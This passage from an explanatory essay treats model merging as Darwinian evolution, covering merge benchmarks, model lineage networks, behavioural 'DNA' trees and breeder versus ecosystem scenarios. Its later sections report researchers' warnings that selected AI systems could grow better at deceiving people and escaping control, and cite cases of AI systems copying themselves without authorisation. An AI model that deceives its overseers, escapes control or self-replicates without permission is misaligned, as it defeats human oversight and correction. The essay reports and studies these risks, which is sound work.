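| Best greedy merge | 50.94 | 80.11 | 75.13 | 68.72 |
| Best merge with the remedy | 54.85 | 79.37 | 73.31 | 69.13 |

The greedy search reached its best score in the second generation. The reported gains imply that the best model's parents were OpenChat and a merge of OpenChat with MetaMath, so Instruct, by far the best of the three original models at TruthfulQA, contributed nothing to it. The remedy brought Instruct back, since the first merge it added has exactly the same scores as one that Hu and colleagues had made from all three models. Merging the best greedy model with this one raised the average to 69.06, and two more generations raised it to 69.13.

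So the remedy worked by recovering a lost parent. The improvement came entirely from TruthfulQA, while the other two scores fell slightly. A lead of 0.41 points is also small, given that the search chose its winners on the same questions it used for the final comparison. Merging at random reached 68.55. In a repeat with Llama 2, the remedy's lead was only 0.2 points, but it was 1.1 points when a programming test replaced Winogrande. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that kinship does not support sustained evolution. Choosing distant relatives adds no variation, but it makes better use of what remains, which Abrantes and colleagues also try to do with M2N2's competition for questions.

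Their other suggestion is to stop merging when kinship among the best models exceeds 0.9, which they estimate saves about 30% of the time with little loss of performance. A developer should also keep the original parents' files. A saved model from the first generation can be used unchanged as a parent in the twentieth, whereas an animal breeder who loses a bloodline has to find it elsewhere. The variance in the table falls only among the latest models, and the earlier variation remains in the archive unless somebody deletes it.

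### From family trees to networks

A fine-tuned model has one parent, so a base model and its fine-tuned descendants form a tree. Merging gives a model two or more parents and joins separate branches, which turns the tree into a network. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the recorded relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found some lineages nearly 40 generations deep. They compare fine-tuning to asexual reproduction and merging to sexual reproduction. They excluded merges when measuring how similar related models are, so that each model in that analysis would have at most one parent. Merges were considerably rarer than other kinds of derived model.

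Models in the same family resembled one another, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parents. Laufer and colleagues conclude that traits change quickly and in consistent directions. For example, the licence differed between parent and child in 15% of cases, and the listed task in 23%.

However, they compared the tags and documentation that developers upload, not the models' weights. The documentation of about 30% of derived models contains a phrase indicating that software generated it. Two siblings made with the same software may therefore share a lot of text that their parent lacks. But siblings' weights should normally be closer to their parent's than to each other's. For example, if two siblings' task vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, each sibling is at a distance of 1 from the parent and 1.41 from the other. The study is therefore good evidence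 about how developers describe and license models, but it doesn't show how similar the models themselves are.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that as merging becomes more popular, nearly all the models on Hugging Face may become connected in one network. A merge between two separate families connects all their members. However, averaging usually works only when the parents share a base, and models that share a base already belong to the same family. Merging them adds a loop to that family without connecting it to another. Connecting separate families would take a rarer method, such as stacking layers from unrelated models. Missing records could also make one family look like two until a merge links them.

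Records are often missing, and developers of closed models may publish none, so Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, infer family relationships from behaviour. Their program gives each model the same 600 prompts, drawn from six public datasets, and converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It joins each model's lists into one, then makes this combined list much shorter by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves the distances between models. Algorithms from evolutionary biology then build a tree from these distances. For 305 language models, the tree agreed with their known release order and with a major change in architecture. Comparisons between models also revealed undocumented relationships.

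Wu and colleagues call the shortened list a model's DNA, but it summarises what the model does, so it corresponds more closely to an organism's visible traits. Models can behave alike for reasons other than descent. A distilled model, for instance, may answer very much like its teacher. A tree also can't show all of a merged model's parents, because it gives each model only one line of ancestors. Anyone who has the files of a plain merge and its suspected parents can test its ancestry better by subtracting the base model's weights from each and checking whether the merged model's change is a weighted sum of the parents' changes.

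### Whether this counts as Darwinian heredity

A family network records descent, but evolution requires more. *Cognitive Architecture with Evolutionary Dynamics Solves Insight Problem* takes its conditions for evolution from the biologist John Maynard Smith. Units must multiply, vary, and pass on traits to their offspring. Evolution follows if those traits also affect how well the units multiply.

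Models meet the first condition easily because a weight file can be copied exactly, and they also resemble their parents. Under the assumptions of the variance calculation, a merged weight has a correlation of 0.71 with either parent's weight after equal averaging, compared with 0.5 after a random choice between the parents. Blending therefore produces a closer resemblance to the parents than particulate inheritance does, but it does not keep the offspring different from one another. That is why Jenkin's argument was an objection to natural selection and not to heredity.

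Merging can still count as recombination even though the parent models need a shared base. Most animals can breed only within their own species, and linear mode connectivity similarly limits which models can be merged into one that works.

Traits that don't change in proportion to the weights are harder to select for. When Zhou and Rodolà merged a misaligned adapter equally with a harmless one, the merges kept half of the misaligned adapter's weight change but only about 1% of its broad misalignment. People select models by their behaviour, so if a useful trait shrinks in the same way, they have almost nothing to select for in the offspring. Biological traits can also have thresholds, and the effect of a gene can depend on other genes. Animal breeders deal with this by measuring heritability separately for each trait. They plot the offspring's values against the average of their parents'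 values, and the slope of the line shows how strongly the trait responds to selection. A researcher with a few hundred merges could do the same for refusal, mathematics or any other trait. A steep slope would show that choosing better parents reliably gives better merges, whatever happens to individual weights.

Repeated merging can be Darwinian evolution even when people choose the parents, as they usually do. Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with domestic breeding. But a model's success as a parent then depends on what its breeders want. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* points out that even in neuroevolution, where networks compete in an evolving population, an outside algorithm does the copying and adds the mutations. The same is true of merging. Automerger, a project that merged random pairs of top-ranked models, came close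 to a complete cycle, because a high score made a model eligible to be a parent and a good merge could then enter the rankings itself. But people had written the program, supplied the computers and chosen the tests, and they could stop it at any time.

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry call this kind of arrangement a breeder scenario. In an April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, they warn that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. According to the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, humans in a breeder scenario set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They expect the ecosystem scenario to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, which have already appeared in experiments with much simpler digital organisms.

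Their argument also gives a reason to worry about breeding. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, explains in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that thousands of years of breeding made domestic animals easier to control, whereas selecting AI systems for intelligence could make them better at deceiving people and escaping control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that they overstate how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeders must judge complex systems by their behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. This problem already applies to merging, since a merged model chosen for its skills can have dispositions that nobody tested. They also cite recent cases in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation, but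 concede that this was not yet a result of evolution.

Recombination plays a smaller part in their case than the comparison with breeding might suggest. The abstract proposes that regulators "treat model variants as genetic material", without mentioning merging. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, report that the paper includes merges in this material, along with adapters and fine-tuned models, and recommend that developers of high-impact systems record those systems' lineage. Such records would be useful whether or not merging is Darwinian, because a tester who knows a model's parents knows which fields to test. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how the paper also compares an AI that finds and incorporates useful code to bacteria that acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes from other lineages. The AI takes in that code as a working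 unit, which is quite different from averaging two sets of weights.

Rana and Singh also list merging among the mechanisms that create variation, alongside fine-tuning and self-modification. A single merge does create a new model, and if it combines two skills, selection may have something new to favour. But repeated plain averaging reduces the differences between models, so a regulator who counted merges to measure how fast a population was diversifying could conclude that it was becoming more varied when it was becoming less so.

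Kruijssen (2026), in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, writes that AI models typically don't produce offspring by combining their parameters, and treats model soups and NEAT as interesting exceptions. Merges are rare, as Laufer and colleagues also found, but this view understates their importance, because Cohere built a commercial model by merging specialist models. Kruijssen's broader claim, that heritable variation is not naturally present in modern AI, is too strong. Fine-tuned versions of one base model differ from one another, and their copies and further fine-tuned descendants inherit many of those differences.

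Kruijssen proposes creating variation by repeatedly making random changes to the models in a group, then giving more influence to those that have recently been accurate. The changes make most of the models worse, but when conditions shift unpredictably, one of them may already suit the new conditions. In simulations with simple linear models, the altered group contained the best model after about 80% of such shifts. The method has not had a comparable test on large language models, where random changes to billions of weights may be much less useful. But the reason for wanting new variation also applies to merging. Models that only average their weights with one another will end up nearly identical, and if the task then changes, none is likely to be much better prepared than the rest.
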